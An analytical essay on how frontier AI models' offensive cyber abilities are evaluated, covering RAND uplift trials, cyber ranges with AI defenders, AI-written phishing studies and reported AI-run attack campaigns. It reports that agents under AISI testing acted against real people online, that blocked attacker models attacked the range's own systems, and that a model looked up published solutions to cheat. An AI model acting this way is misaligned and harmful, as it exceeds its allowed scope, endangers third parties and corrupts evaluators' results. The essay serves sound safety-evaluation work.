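### RAND's two studies

The first study, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), was a randomized trial commissioned by AISI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three attack chains made up of CTF challenges. Half had access to AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

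The AI helped very little. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without it. On the easiest chain, completion rates with AI were 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical backgrounds, but the differences in completion were generally not statistically significant. Novices gained most on the first questions in a chain, so AI may have helped them get started more than it helped them carry out the attack. Half of those with AI access had a model refuse to answer at least once.

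A non-significant result doesn't rule out an effect. If the two skill groups were the same size, each comparison had about 40 people on each side, and the margin of error could have been as large as 22 points. An 18-point gain would matter a great deal if it were real. The harder chains are even less informative about uplift, because nearly everyone failed them, whichever group they were in.

In a June 2026 RAND follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that runs commands itself, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The models solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. People in the first study had been allowed eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process stopped responding.

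RAND changed both the models and how people used them between the two studies, so the results can't show how much each change contributed. Participants in the first study had to understand a chatbot's advice and act on it, while in the second an agent did that work. Most benchmarks also run a model as an agent, so their scores are more relevant to the second study. A high score could have overstated what a novice would achieve with a chatbot in 2025 and still been a fair guide to what the same novice could do with an agent the next year.

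The follow-up also has weaknesses. No novices took part, so the claim that they could carry out such attacks rests on how simple the prompts were. One model also used progress that another had left on the target. Sperisen and colleagues present this as a warning about real systems that nobody has fully cleaned up, but it also gave at least one attempt a head start.

Together, the studies support both sides of the argument about risk. Evaluators who had tracked agents' abilities broadly would have had a warning that the human trial's results might not last. But the most informative figures in the follow-up are the cost of the attack and a comparison with what people could do before, which is the kind of evidence Lukošiūtė and Swanda had asked for.

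### What data would settle the matter

To test directly whether scores on short tasks predict whole intrusions, evaluators would need to run the same models on new short tasks and on many different networks, with the same agent software and comparable budgets. The published comparisons cover too few models and too few networks. Four models would rank in the same order on both kinds of test by chance one time in 24, and six models one time in 720. The six models would also have to differ enough in ability for their ranking to be reliable.

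Publishing predictions before running the attacks would be even more convincing. Anyone can find a formula that links old short-task scores to old range results, as the example with four problems shows. A useful formula would also have to predict how often a new model completes a network it hasn't attempted, and preferably the step where it gets stuck. Records of how models got each flag, like those of Milner and colleagues, would show whether a prediction failed because of the model or because of a badly designed task.

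The evidence on attacks by people with AI help lacks a trial in which novices use current agents. Comparing old and new models, each as a chatbot and as an agent, would separate the effects of the two changes that RAND made at once. Such trials are slow, and models may improve before the results appear. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run randomized trials of AI use. The paper describes some emerging solutions, including standard libraries of tasks and test software with recorded versions, which would make it easier to compare trials.

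Even if puzzle scores perfectly predicted range scores, we still wouldn't know whether range scores predict success in attacks on real companies. AISI said in April that it would track how well AI-enabled penetration testing, in which testers attack systems to find their weaknesses, performs on real-world systems. If it publishes success rates for models it has also tested on short tasks and ranges, others could compare all three.

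## Do past attacks represent attacks made with AI?

Several scenario sets rest on the assumption that the attacks people made before AI are a fair guide to the ones they will make with it. Google DeepMind chose its seven types of attack partly because they were prevalent, and SaferAI preferred attacks that had been common in the past. Criminals and spies now use AI against real organizations, and records of those attacks can help test this assumption.

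Choosing scenarios from records of past attacks limits speculation, but AI may change which attacks are worth making. A break-in that takes a skilled person three weeks may not be worth the time against a small company, but it may be if software can do it overnight for a few dollars. Past records may therefore give such attacks too little weight, just as a price index based on last year's shopping gives too little weight to goods that people now buy more of because they have become much cheaper.

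A test set that matches the mix of past attacks could badly misrepresent attacks made with AI. Suppose 90 of every 100 past attacks were quick and 10 were laborious. If AI makes the laborious ones ten times as common and doesn't affect the rest, their share rises from 10% to 53%, but they still make up only 10% of the test set. If AI instead makes every kind of attack ten times as common, there are far more victims, but the old proportions are still right. So the dispute is largely about whether AI has changed the mix of attacks or only their number and speed.

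### What each kind of record leaves out

AI companies have the most direct evidence, because they can see what attackers ask their models to do, sometimes before there is a victim. But each company sees only its own services, and no company can read the logs of an open model that runs on an attacker's own machine. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said attacks had become faster and cheaper largely because hacking software was widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

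Companies also choose which cases to study and publish, as Anthropic did with the banned accounts that Guru and colleagues classified. Anthropic describes the cases in its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) as the "most notable and novel" it had found, and says they aren't typical. Because Anthropic selected the cases in both collections, they can't show how common a kind of attack is.

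Google's 12,000 recorded attempts are also limited as evidence because a request to a chatbot is not a successful attack. The same problem affects the risk scores that Guru and colleagues gave to accounts. They add up scores for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact, so someone who has built working malware gets a substantial score even before there is a known victim. Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any of them is zero. Their method makes sense for deciding whom to investigate, but, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge, the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

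Incident responders see attacks that succeeded at least in part, but only those that victims noticed and wanted help with. They often have to infer from traces whether the attacker used AI. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) lists unusually fast decisions and rapid changes after failed requests among the signs of AI use. (The FBI now calls artificial intelligence "super intelligence" because of an executive order from the Trump administration.) An attacker who asked a chatbot for advice and then typed the commands by hand might show neither sign, so responders could easily record the attack as one made without AI.

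Public databases have a different bias, toward large events that somebody disclosed. A small firm that quietly pays a ransom won't appear in them.

Government agencies can combine several kinds of evidence. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* draws on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. This gives the agency a wider view than any one company has, but outsiders can't check the classified part. Agencies also publish few numbers that an evaluator could use to calculate how frequent AI-assisted attacks are. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had responded to "numerous" AI-assisted incidents, but its spokesperson wouldn't say how many federal agencies were affected.

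### From routine help to campaigns run by AI

In January 2025, Google reported on attempts to misuse its chatbot, Gemini. State-backed hackers from more than 20 countries had used it but had not found any new techniques or vulnerabilities, according to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*. SiliconANGLE's *Google report finds state-based hackers are using AI for research* (2025) explains that the hackers mostly wanted help with common tasks such as reconnaissance, research on vulnerabilities and writing content. This suggests that AI was saving time on familiar kinds of attack, and that evaluators had little reason to change their mix of scenarios.

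Nine months later, the Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) said attackers were now "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations", including tools that changed their behavior while running. Sandra Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, wrote more cautiously that attackers were "experimenting with deploying" such malware. An experiment shows that an attacker finds the malware promising, but not that it works better than ordinary malware.

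The same month, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a much larger change. The company had discovered the campaign in September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Underhill's *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), AI carried out up to 90% of the intrusion activity. The attackers, the espionage group that Guru and colleagues rated as the highest risk, had connected Claude to open-source security tools.

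The website AI CERTs reports that some researchers urged caution because there had been little independent validation. Their objection is reasonable, since outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's logs. The 90% is also hard to interpret. AI CERTs describes it as a share of tactical steps, but some steps are harder than others, as in a cyber range. If people chose the targets and made a few crucial decisions, the remaining 10% could have required much of the skill.

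Later evidence makes Anthropic's general claim more credible, though not the exact figure. In late November 2026, Switzerland's cyber agency confirmed its first attacks in which an AI agent helped carry out the intrusion, according to Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*. Anthropic had said in September that the method of the 2025 campaign had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Its report includes these cases:

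| Attacker | What AI was used for | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Operator whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage | Every phase, from reconnaissance to stealing data and keeping access | More than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe |
| Chinese-speaking group that included undergraduates | Searching for software flaws | More than a dozen possible zero-days in a month |
| Suspected affiliate of the ShinyHunters crime group | Nearly all the work of stealing access credentials after breaching a software supplier | More than 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours |

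*AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes the second case. The zero-days are only "possible" ones, so the number that would have worked in an attack may be smaller.

Anthropic concludes that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it. A lone activist, criminals and a state operator all ran campaigns against several victims that the company believes would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. This is an expert judgment, because nobody observed the same attackers working without AI. The cases were selected for being unusual, but they are still good evidence that more kinds of attacker can now run such campaigns.

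In a rough comparison between the first and second halves of the year to March 2026, the share of accounts in Guru and colleagues' study that had at least a medium risk score rose from 33% to 56%. The most common techniques barely changed, but activity shifted modestly toward work inside networks that attackers had already entered. Exploring accounts rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while developing tools fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. If the rest of the rise is real, attacks could become considerably more dangerous while the list of most common techniques stays almost the same.

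### The warnings of late 2026

The NCSC predicted much of this in a forecast for the period to 2027, which said AI would probably increase the number and impact of intrusions by improving existing methods, not by creating new ones. It also expected most groups to adapt commercial and open-source models. Both predictions have held up well so far. Anthropic's cases seem to weaken the NCSC's view that only highly capable states would soon exploit AI's "full potential" in advanced operations, although "full potential" is so vague that this view is hard to disprove.

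On November 3, 2026, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Exploitation and AI-assisted attacks are different counts, so the two reports don't quite contradict each other, but they suggest that even a well-informed agency may need weeks or months to recognize a change.

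The NCSC linked the rise to "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct AI agents through the stages of an attack and were originally meant for authorized security testers. Martin reports that the agency found they made attackers faster, more persistent and more thorough in their searches, at low cost. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The agency also said that these attacks are noisy and therefore easy to detect for now.

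That last point weakens the finding that nothing is new. An agency can classify only the attacks it knows about, and it is more likely to know about noisy ones, so its records would tend to miss a stealthy attack that used a new method.

CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) similarly concludes that these frameworks change neither attackers' methods nor the vulnerabilities they target. But it says the frameworks let attackers reach more organizations and try a greater variety of routes. For an evaluator, the greater variety matters as much as the wider reach, because a set of scenarios that includes every familiar method can still give too little weight to routes that attackers once rarely tried.

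Otto summarizes a more alarming account from the Italian cyber agency, which observed a system of six AI agents, one to coordinate and five to carry out the phases of an attack. The agents compromised large numbers of systems within hours, without human help. The agency said such tools gave less experienced attackers a reach they had rarely had before. But Ian Gray of the security company Flashpoint told Otto that criminals were still working out how to run the frameworks, and that some were looking for tutors. Lack of skill evidently still limits some attackers, though Gray expects paid services could remove this barrier, as they did for ransomware.

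In the latest warning, on December 5, the FBI said that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October, and that attackers had automated phases from reconnaissance to the removal of data. The FBI didn't identify the attackers or the American agencies they had targeted (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

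### Do the new attacks fit existing lists?

Guru and colleagues found that every action in their data fitted ATT&CK, but their method made a good fit likely, which weakens the finding as evidence for using past attacks. They summarized each account's activity, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched these to ATT&CK. This process might have left out anything that wasn't recognizable as a technique, such as the way an attacker linked the steps together. They noticed the missing entry for automatic chaining by studying whole campaigns, not by counting actions that failed to match.

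A match with ATT&CK also doesn't show that a scenario set is representative, because the catalogue lists only methods. To compare recent attacks with SaferAI's nine scenarios, for example, a researcher would need to know the attacker, target and goal of each incident. Official warnings often leave these out.

### Choosing by frequency, severity or novelty

The evidence mostly supports keeping familiar methods in a set of typical attacks. British and American officials say that attackers are exploiting known weaknesses, and NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to fundamentally change attackers' goals. Past attacks are a less reliable guide to how common each kind of attack is now. AI may make attacks on poorly protected organizations more common because agents can check so many of them, and no published count shows how much this has happened.

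In SaferAI's estimates, the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor to the rise in expected losses, but officials now emphasize in their warnings how many organizations one attacker can reach. The two aren't directly comparable, because SaferAI estimated losses and the officials describe activity. A thousand extra attempts may cause little damage if nearly all fail. Still, data from real campaigns could now replace some of the guesses SaferAI's experts had to make about attempts.

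For an evaluator looking for severe harm, the records are mainly useful as evidence of whether the barriers that kept serious attacks rare still exist. SaferAI excluded scenarios in which hobbyists attack critical infrastructure because it considered them unrealistic. The Italian report and Anthropic's cases give a reason to reconsider such exclusions, but Gray's account suggests that the barriers haven't disappeared.

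The records contain less evidence about the worst possible damage. According to Anthropic's September report, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. They also claimed they could control the current in electric-car chargers belonging to an energy company's customers. That would be closer to sabotage than theft, but Anthropic reports it only as the attackers' claim.

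Novelty is the hardest criterion to apply because people mean different things by it. The official reports contain few scenarios that use a new method, but more that are new because of their speed or their attacker. The suspected Russian operator's agents rebuilt malware each time security products detected it, until it went undetected. Attackers have long revised their tools after detection, but Anthropic thinks they may now be able to do it faster than defenders can respond. Each step may be familiar, but a test that included only the first break-in would not measure how quickly attackers can revise their tools.

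The lack of new methods is also weak evidence about what AI can do. Attackers have little reason to invent anything while old weaknesses still work, and AI makes those weaknesses easier to find. The attackers in Anthropic's September report also didn't use the company's most capable models for hacking. On December 1, a week after saying that attackers were exploiting nothing new, the NCSC called the Astra models' success on Zero Energy "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Both statements can be true, because the first is about what attackers had done with the tools they had, and the second is about a test of newer models with their safeguards off. An evaluator who includes only recorded attacks won't test for abilities like these until someone has used them in an attack.

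## What the tests leave out: defenders, people and the open internet

Zero Energy had no defenders watching for intruders, no employees to deceive and no internet connection. Many hacking puzzles and ranges lack these too, and researchers disagree about whether a test without them can represent a real intrusion. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues argue that a range becomes "a puzzle with a fixed solution" if nothing in it changes except in response to the attacker. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives the case for simpler tests. A model that completes a task has shown it can do at least that much, although it isn't clear how far the ability carries over to other settings. AISI took a similar view when it called its Zero Energy results a floor.

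Leaving out defenders makes an attack easier, but leaving out people and the internet usually makes it harder, since the attacker can't trick anyone into handing over a password or look up how an unfamiliar product works. A success rate in these tests therefore isn't a minimum success rate against real companies.

### What defenders change

An attacker who fails in an undefended range loses only time, but a failed attempt on a defended network may also raise an alert. The defenders may then disconnect a machine, change passwords or block the attacker's address, which can undo hours of work. The attacker has to weigh quiet methods against quick ones and decide when another attempt isn't worth the risk.

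Persistence is worth less when defenders can throw the attacker out. Suppose each action carries a 1% chance of that happening. An attacker who takes 100 actions then has a 37% chance of staying in (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), but one who takes 300 has only a 5% chance. In AISI's undefended ranges, models got further the more tokens they used. With defenders present, some of the extra attempts made with those tokens would probably have got them caught.

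But many victims have security software and don't act on its alerts, as happened at Target in 2013. An undefended range is a reasonable model of a company like that.

### AI agents that attack and defend at once

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, October 2025) reports on 23 matches between teams of AI agents. Each team had two agents running Claude Sonnet 4, one to attack and one to defend. The teams received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes to break into the other side's machine while protecting their own. Hack The Box's platform gave points for capturing flags and for keeping services running.

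The researchers compared how often attackers got in with how often defenders succeeded, using three definitions of a successful defense.

| What counts as success | Teams (of 46) | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: getting into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defense: fixing at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defense: fixing a flaw and keeping all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defense: the same, with no intrusion at any point | 7 | 15.2% |

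Defenders did significantly better than attackers by the first definition. They did somewhat worse by the other two, but those differences weren't statistically significant. Many defenders fixed a flaw but broke something else, often by changing settings unrelated to the flaw.

A fourth definition counts a defense as successful whenever the opponent fails to get in. By that measure, defenders succeeded in 33 of 46 cases, or 72%. This is too generous, because some attackers failed without any help from the defenders. Balassone and colleagues often couldn't tell whether an attack had failed because of a good defense, a missed flaw or an agent that did very little.

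The researchers conclude that attack and defense were nearly equal once defenders had to keep services running, but they have too little data to support this. Under the strictest definition, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 4-point advantage for defenders to a 30-point advantage for attackers. They also treated the two teams in a match as independent, which they call cautious because it makes differences harder to detect. This supports the one difference they found but weakens their claim to have found no difference elsewhere.

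The format also favors short attacks. Only one team gained full control of its opponent's machine in the 15 minutes, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15 hours to complete Zero Energy. People sometimes had to redirect the agents. The study is most useful for showing how much the results depend on the definition of a good defense, which evaluators have to choose when they add defenders to a range.

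### Ranges with active defenders

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues put defenders into larger networks in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was always the attacker. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model from Alias Robotics, where several of the researchers work. Defenders knew the network's layout and had administrators' passwords, while the attacker had to discover everything. On the two most realistic networks, defenders also had a 30-minute head start.

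| Network | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 0 to 4 flags | 0 to 4 flags |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 0 to 21 flags | 0 to 20 flags |
| Company network | 11 of 13 machines taken | 6 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| Two linked organizations | All 15 taken, over several sessions | None | None |

The ranges in the first two rows reflect where the researchers placed the defenders. A single agent guarding one of the 30 machines made almost no difference. The attacker captured no flags when every machine had an agent, or when one central agent controlled them all. A network "with active defenders" can therefore be almost as easy to attack as an undefended one.

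According to the paper's summary, defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%, but its results include 4 of 6 flags (67%) and 11 of 13 machines (85%). Some of the zeros are also less impressive because, on the 30-machine network, the successful defenders set up firewalls that made every server unreachable. In a real company, those firewalls would have shut out customers and staff as well as the attacker. Those defenses would have failed under the earlier study's stricter definitions.

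The comparison for the two linked organizations is also uneven. Without a defender, the attacker needed about 48 hours in total and took over only three machines in its first session of about four hours. The defended runs ended after about seven hours and five hours. Opus 4.6 did defend effectively, detecting the attacker after 32 minutes and shutting it out 16 minutes later. But alias2-mini never detected the attack and put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of the organizations' firewalls, so its actions can hardly explain its perfect result. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute that result mainly to strong passwords and other protections already in the network. The attacker faced the same protections in the undefended run, so the shorter time and luck probably contributed too.

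On the company network, detecting the attacker wasn't enough to stop it. Alias2-mini noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, but it changed no passwords and later locked itself out. The attacker took as many machines as it had without any defender. Opus 4.6 took two hours to notice the attacker but had changed the passwords. The attacker still gained control of the network, but the attack took 12 hours instead of 4.

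Real attackers might also be harder to catch. The researchers told the attacking model to work quietly, but it set off thousands of alerts, and they think their results overestimate how well defenders detect intruders. This fits the NCSC's remark that recent AI-driven attacks are noisy. Leaving ordinary users out of the range probably adds to the overestimate, because unusual activity stands out when nobody else is working. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes a range where researchers varied simulated user traffic to see how it affected automated defenders facing an automated attacker. A test of attackers could use simulated users for the same reason.

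Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that ranges with AI defenders won't become saturated, because better models will improve both sides. That may be true, but scores are harder to interpret when both sides change. If the attacker and defender improve at the same rate, the attacker could keep succeeding 40% of the time for years while becoming much better at breaking into ordinary companies. An evaluator who wants to measure the attacker's progress has to keep the defender fixed, and then the range can become saturated like any other.

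### Phishing needs people

Phishing is one of Google DeepMind's seven types, and two of SaferAI's nine scenarios begin with it. It is much rarer in automated tests, probably because a script can check whether a model found a flag but not whether a person would believe an email. 3CB's phishing challenge doesn't test persuasion because the simulated victim opens every link. Nor does one of the defended ranges, where the attacker sent 21 phishing emails but the network had no users to open them. Irregular's simulated employees, though still software, are a better substitute for real people.

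Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) did test real people in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They recruited 101 participants, mostly through universities, for a $5 gift card or donation. A university ethics board reviewed the plan. Participants agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, but the researchers didn't mention phishing or click tracking because that would have made people suspicious. They explained the deception afterwards.

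The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups of about 25. For the two AI groups, a tool searched the web for information about each person, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them a personalized email.

| Email | Clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI, with a person able to make corrections | 56% |

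AI clearly did better than the ordinary email. It is less certain that AI matched the experts, because the groups were so small that the margin of error on the difference is about 28 percentage points. The comparison was also uneven, because the experts wrote one email about research opportunities for their whole group, while the AI tailored each message. Heiding and colleagues expect the experts' approach to work less well on a more varied audience. AI's advantage may lie more in scale than in persuasion, since they estimate that researching and writing a personal email by hand took 34 minutes, while the automated version cost about four cents.

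Later studies show how much the results depend on the setting. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers, and 12 of them (11%) clicked a link. These volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and received up to three within a few days, which may have made them cautious. The messages were also less personal, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that older people are harder to fool than students. The study included no emails written by people, so it can't show how much AI added.

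Two studies asked people to judge emails instead of testing them without their knowledge. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), 70 participants found AI-written phishing emails less suspicious than real phishing emails, and even slightly less suspicious than harmless ones. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) collected 1,436 ratings of AI-written emails, and participants chose to open the link in 36.9% of them. The most personal emails scored about 8 points out of 100 higher for convincingness than the least personal. Studies like these are easier to repeat with each new model than secret tests, but people reading emails for a researcher may behave differently from people clearing their inbox at work.

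### From a click to a break-in

None of these experiments followed a real attack past the click, and a click alone doesn't mean that the attacker has got in. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) analyzes 192,840 simulated phishing emails that an organization sent to its staff between 2016 and 2020. Staff clicked on 12.47% of the emails, but in the campaigns that asked for login details, they entered those details only 2.99% of the time.

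Even 3% may be enough for an attacker who needs only one password. If 100 employees each had an independent 2.99% chance of giving theirs away, at least one would do so about 95% of the time. But staff in the same study reported 5.62% of the emails as suspicious, so by the same calculation at least one of the 100 would almost certainly report the attack. The outcome then depends partly on whether defenders act on the report before the attacker uses the password. Neither a phishing study without defenders nor a range without employees can measure this.

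The uncertainty about what follows a click also affects estimates of harm. Heiding and colleagues had no credible figure for how many clicks earn a criminal money, so they used conversion rates from legitimate marketing. For a criminal who could otherwise earn an average American wage, their estimates for fully automated phishing ranged from a loss of $11 an hour at the lowest conversion rate to a profit of $310 an hour at the highest. More accurate click rates alone won't narrow that range much, because it comes from the conversion rates.

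### Why denial of service goes untested

Denial of service is also on Google DeepMind's list and in one of SaferAI's scenarios, but tests of AI models rarely include it. Impact, the ATT&CK tactic that covers denial of service, was among the least tested tactics in the benchmarks that Missotten and colleagues compared. Google's harder task set is an exception because it covers all seven types on Google's list.

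Evaluators have published little about why they leave out attacks that disrupt or destroy systems. Balassone and colleagues say in their ethics statement that they barred their agents from denial of service and from destroying systems. They were using another company's platform, where flooding a machine with traffic could have disrupted the contest or other customers. An evaluator with a private network wouldn't have that problem, and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory included denial-of-service attacks in its artificial traffic in 1998.

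Testing on a private network might still give an uninformative result. Many large denial-of-service attacks depend on how much traffic the attacker can send and how much the victim can absorb, and in a simulation the designers choose both. A model could easily overwhelm a small test server without being able to disrupt a bank's systems. The harder parts for a real attacker may be gaining control of enough machines and getting around commercial protection services, which a small test network doesn't contain.

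If a range scores only stolen flags or captured machines, an attacker gets no points for taking down every server, and a defender can get full marks by doing the same. Hack The Box partly addresses this problem by awarding points for keeping services running, so an outage counts against someone.

### The open internet

Real attackers use the internet to find tools, read documentation and research their victims. AISI used to give models the same access in its ranges to see what they could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) disclosed that some agents under test had used this access to act against real people and organizations.

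*Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the criticism that followed. Some observers thought it obvious that the models shouldn't have had open internet access. Others thought evaluators shouldn't be surprised when a model that must hack to reach its goal hacks a real system. AISI said it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models but hadn't revisited that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

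AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and made three changes. According to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most testing around October 1. Evaluators now have to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default, and finer controls limit what a model can reach. Software monitors tests as they run and can block actions outside the task. AISI also reviewed the design of its tests, on the assumption that a capable model may try to go beyond its instructions.

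Restricting internet access makes a failure less informative, because the model might have succeeded with a tool or manual that any criminal could download. Success without that help is more impressive. The Astra models completed Zero Energy with no internet access, so the restriction gives no reason to doubt those results.

Restricting internet access makes scores more trustworthy in one respect, because models also use the internet to cheat. Lee and colleagues found this with puzzles, and it happens in ranges too. In one test by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, Opus 4.6 captured 19 of 27 flags, but it had looked up published solutions, and the researchers could verify only 14.

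As a possible compromise, evaluators could give the model a stored copy of the web. OpenAI began doing this in October 2026 when training its most advanced models, according to *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026). In a test, the model could read documentation in the stored copy, and evaluators could remove the solutions. But the model couldn't open accounts, rent servers, write to anyone or send stolen data to an outside service. These activities belong largely to phishing, Resource Development, Command and Control, and Exfiltration, which tests already neglect. Evaluators can build imitations of outside services inside the range, but then they decide in advance which services an attacker might use.

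Monitoring that blocks actions also limits what a test can measure. If the software stops a model from contacting a stranger, the evaluator can't learn whether the attempt would have worked, but could still record it as evidence of what the model will try.

Tests also differ from real crime when they explicitly limit what the model may attack. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had to add such limits after blocked attackers began attacking the systems running the range. Human penetration testers work under similar rules, so a test with limits still resembles a professional exercise. A criminal, however, can go after a supplier or an employee's home computer if the main target is too well protected.

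AISI's new check that every task is solvable by its intended route could also affect realism. The check is sensible, because in some runs of the test behind the incident, faulty instructions had made the task seem impossible without going out of bounds. But much of Zero Energy's value as a test is that it has no intended route. Evaluators can't easily guarantee that such a network is solvable, and AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break the rules. The most realistic networks may therefore need the tightest restrictions on outside access.

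There is no agreed standard for any of this. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says evaluators urgently need to discuss internet access in pre-release tests. OpenAI has also said that standards for test environments need to evolve as models become more capable. For now, two laboratories can test the same model on similar networks but give it different internet access, and their scores won't be comparable unless they publish what the model could reach in each test.
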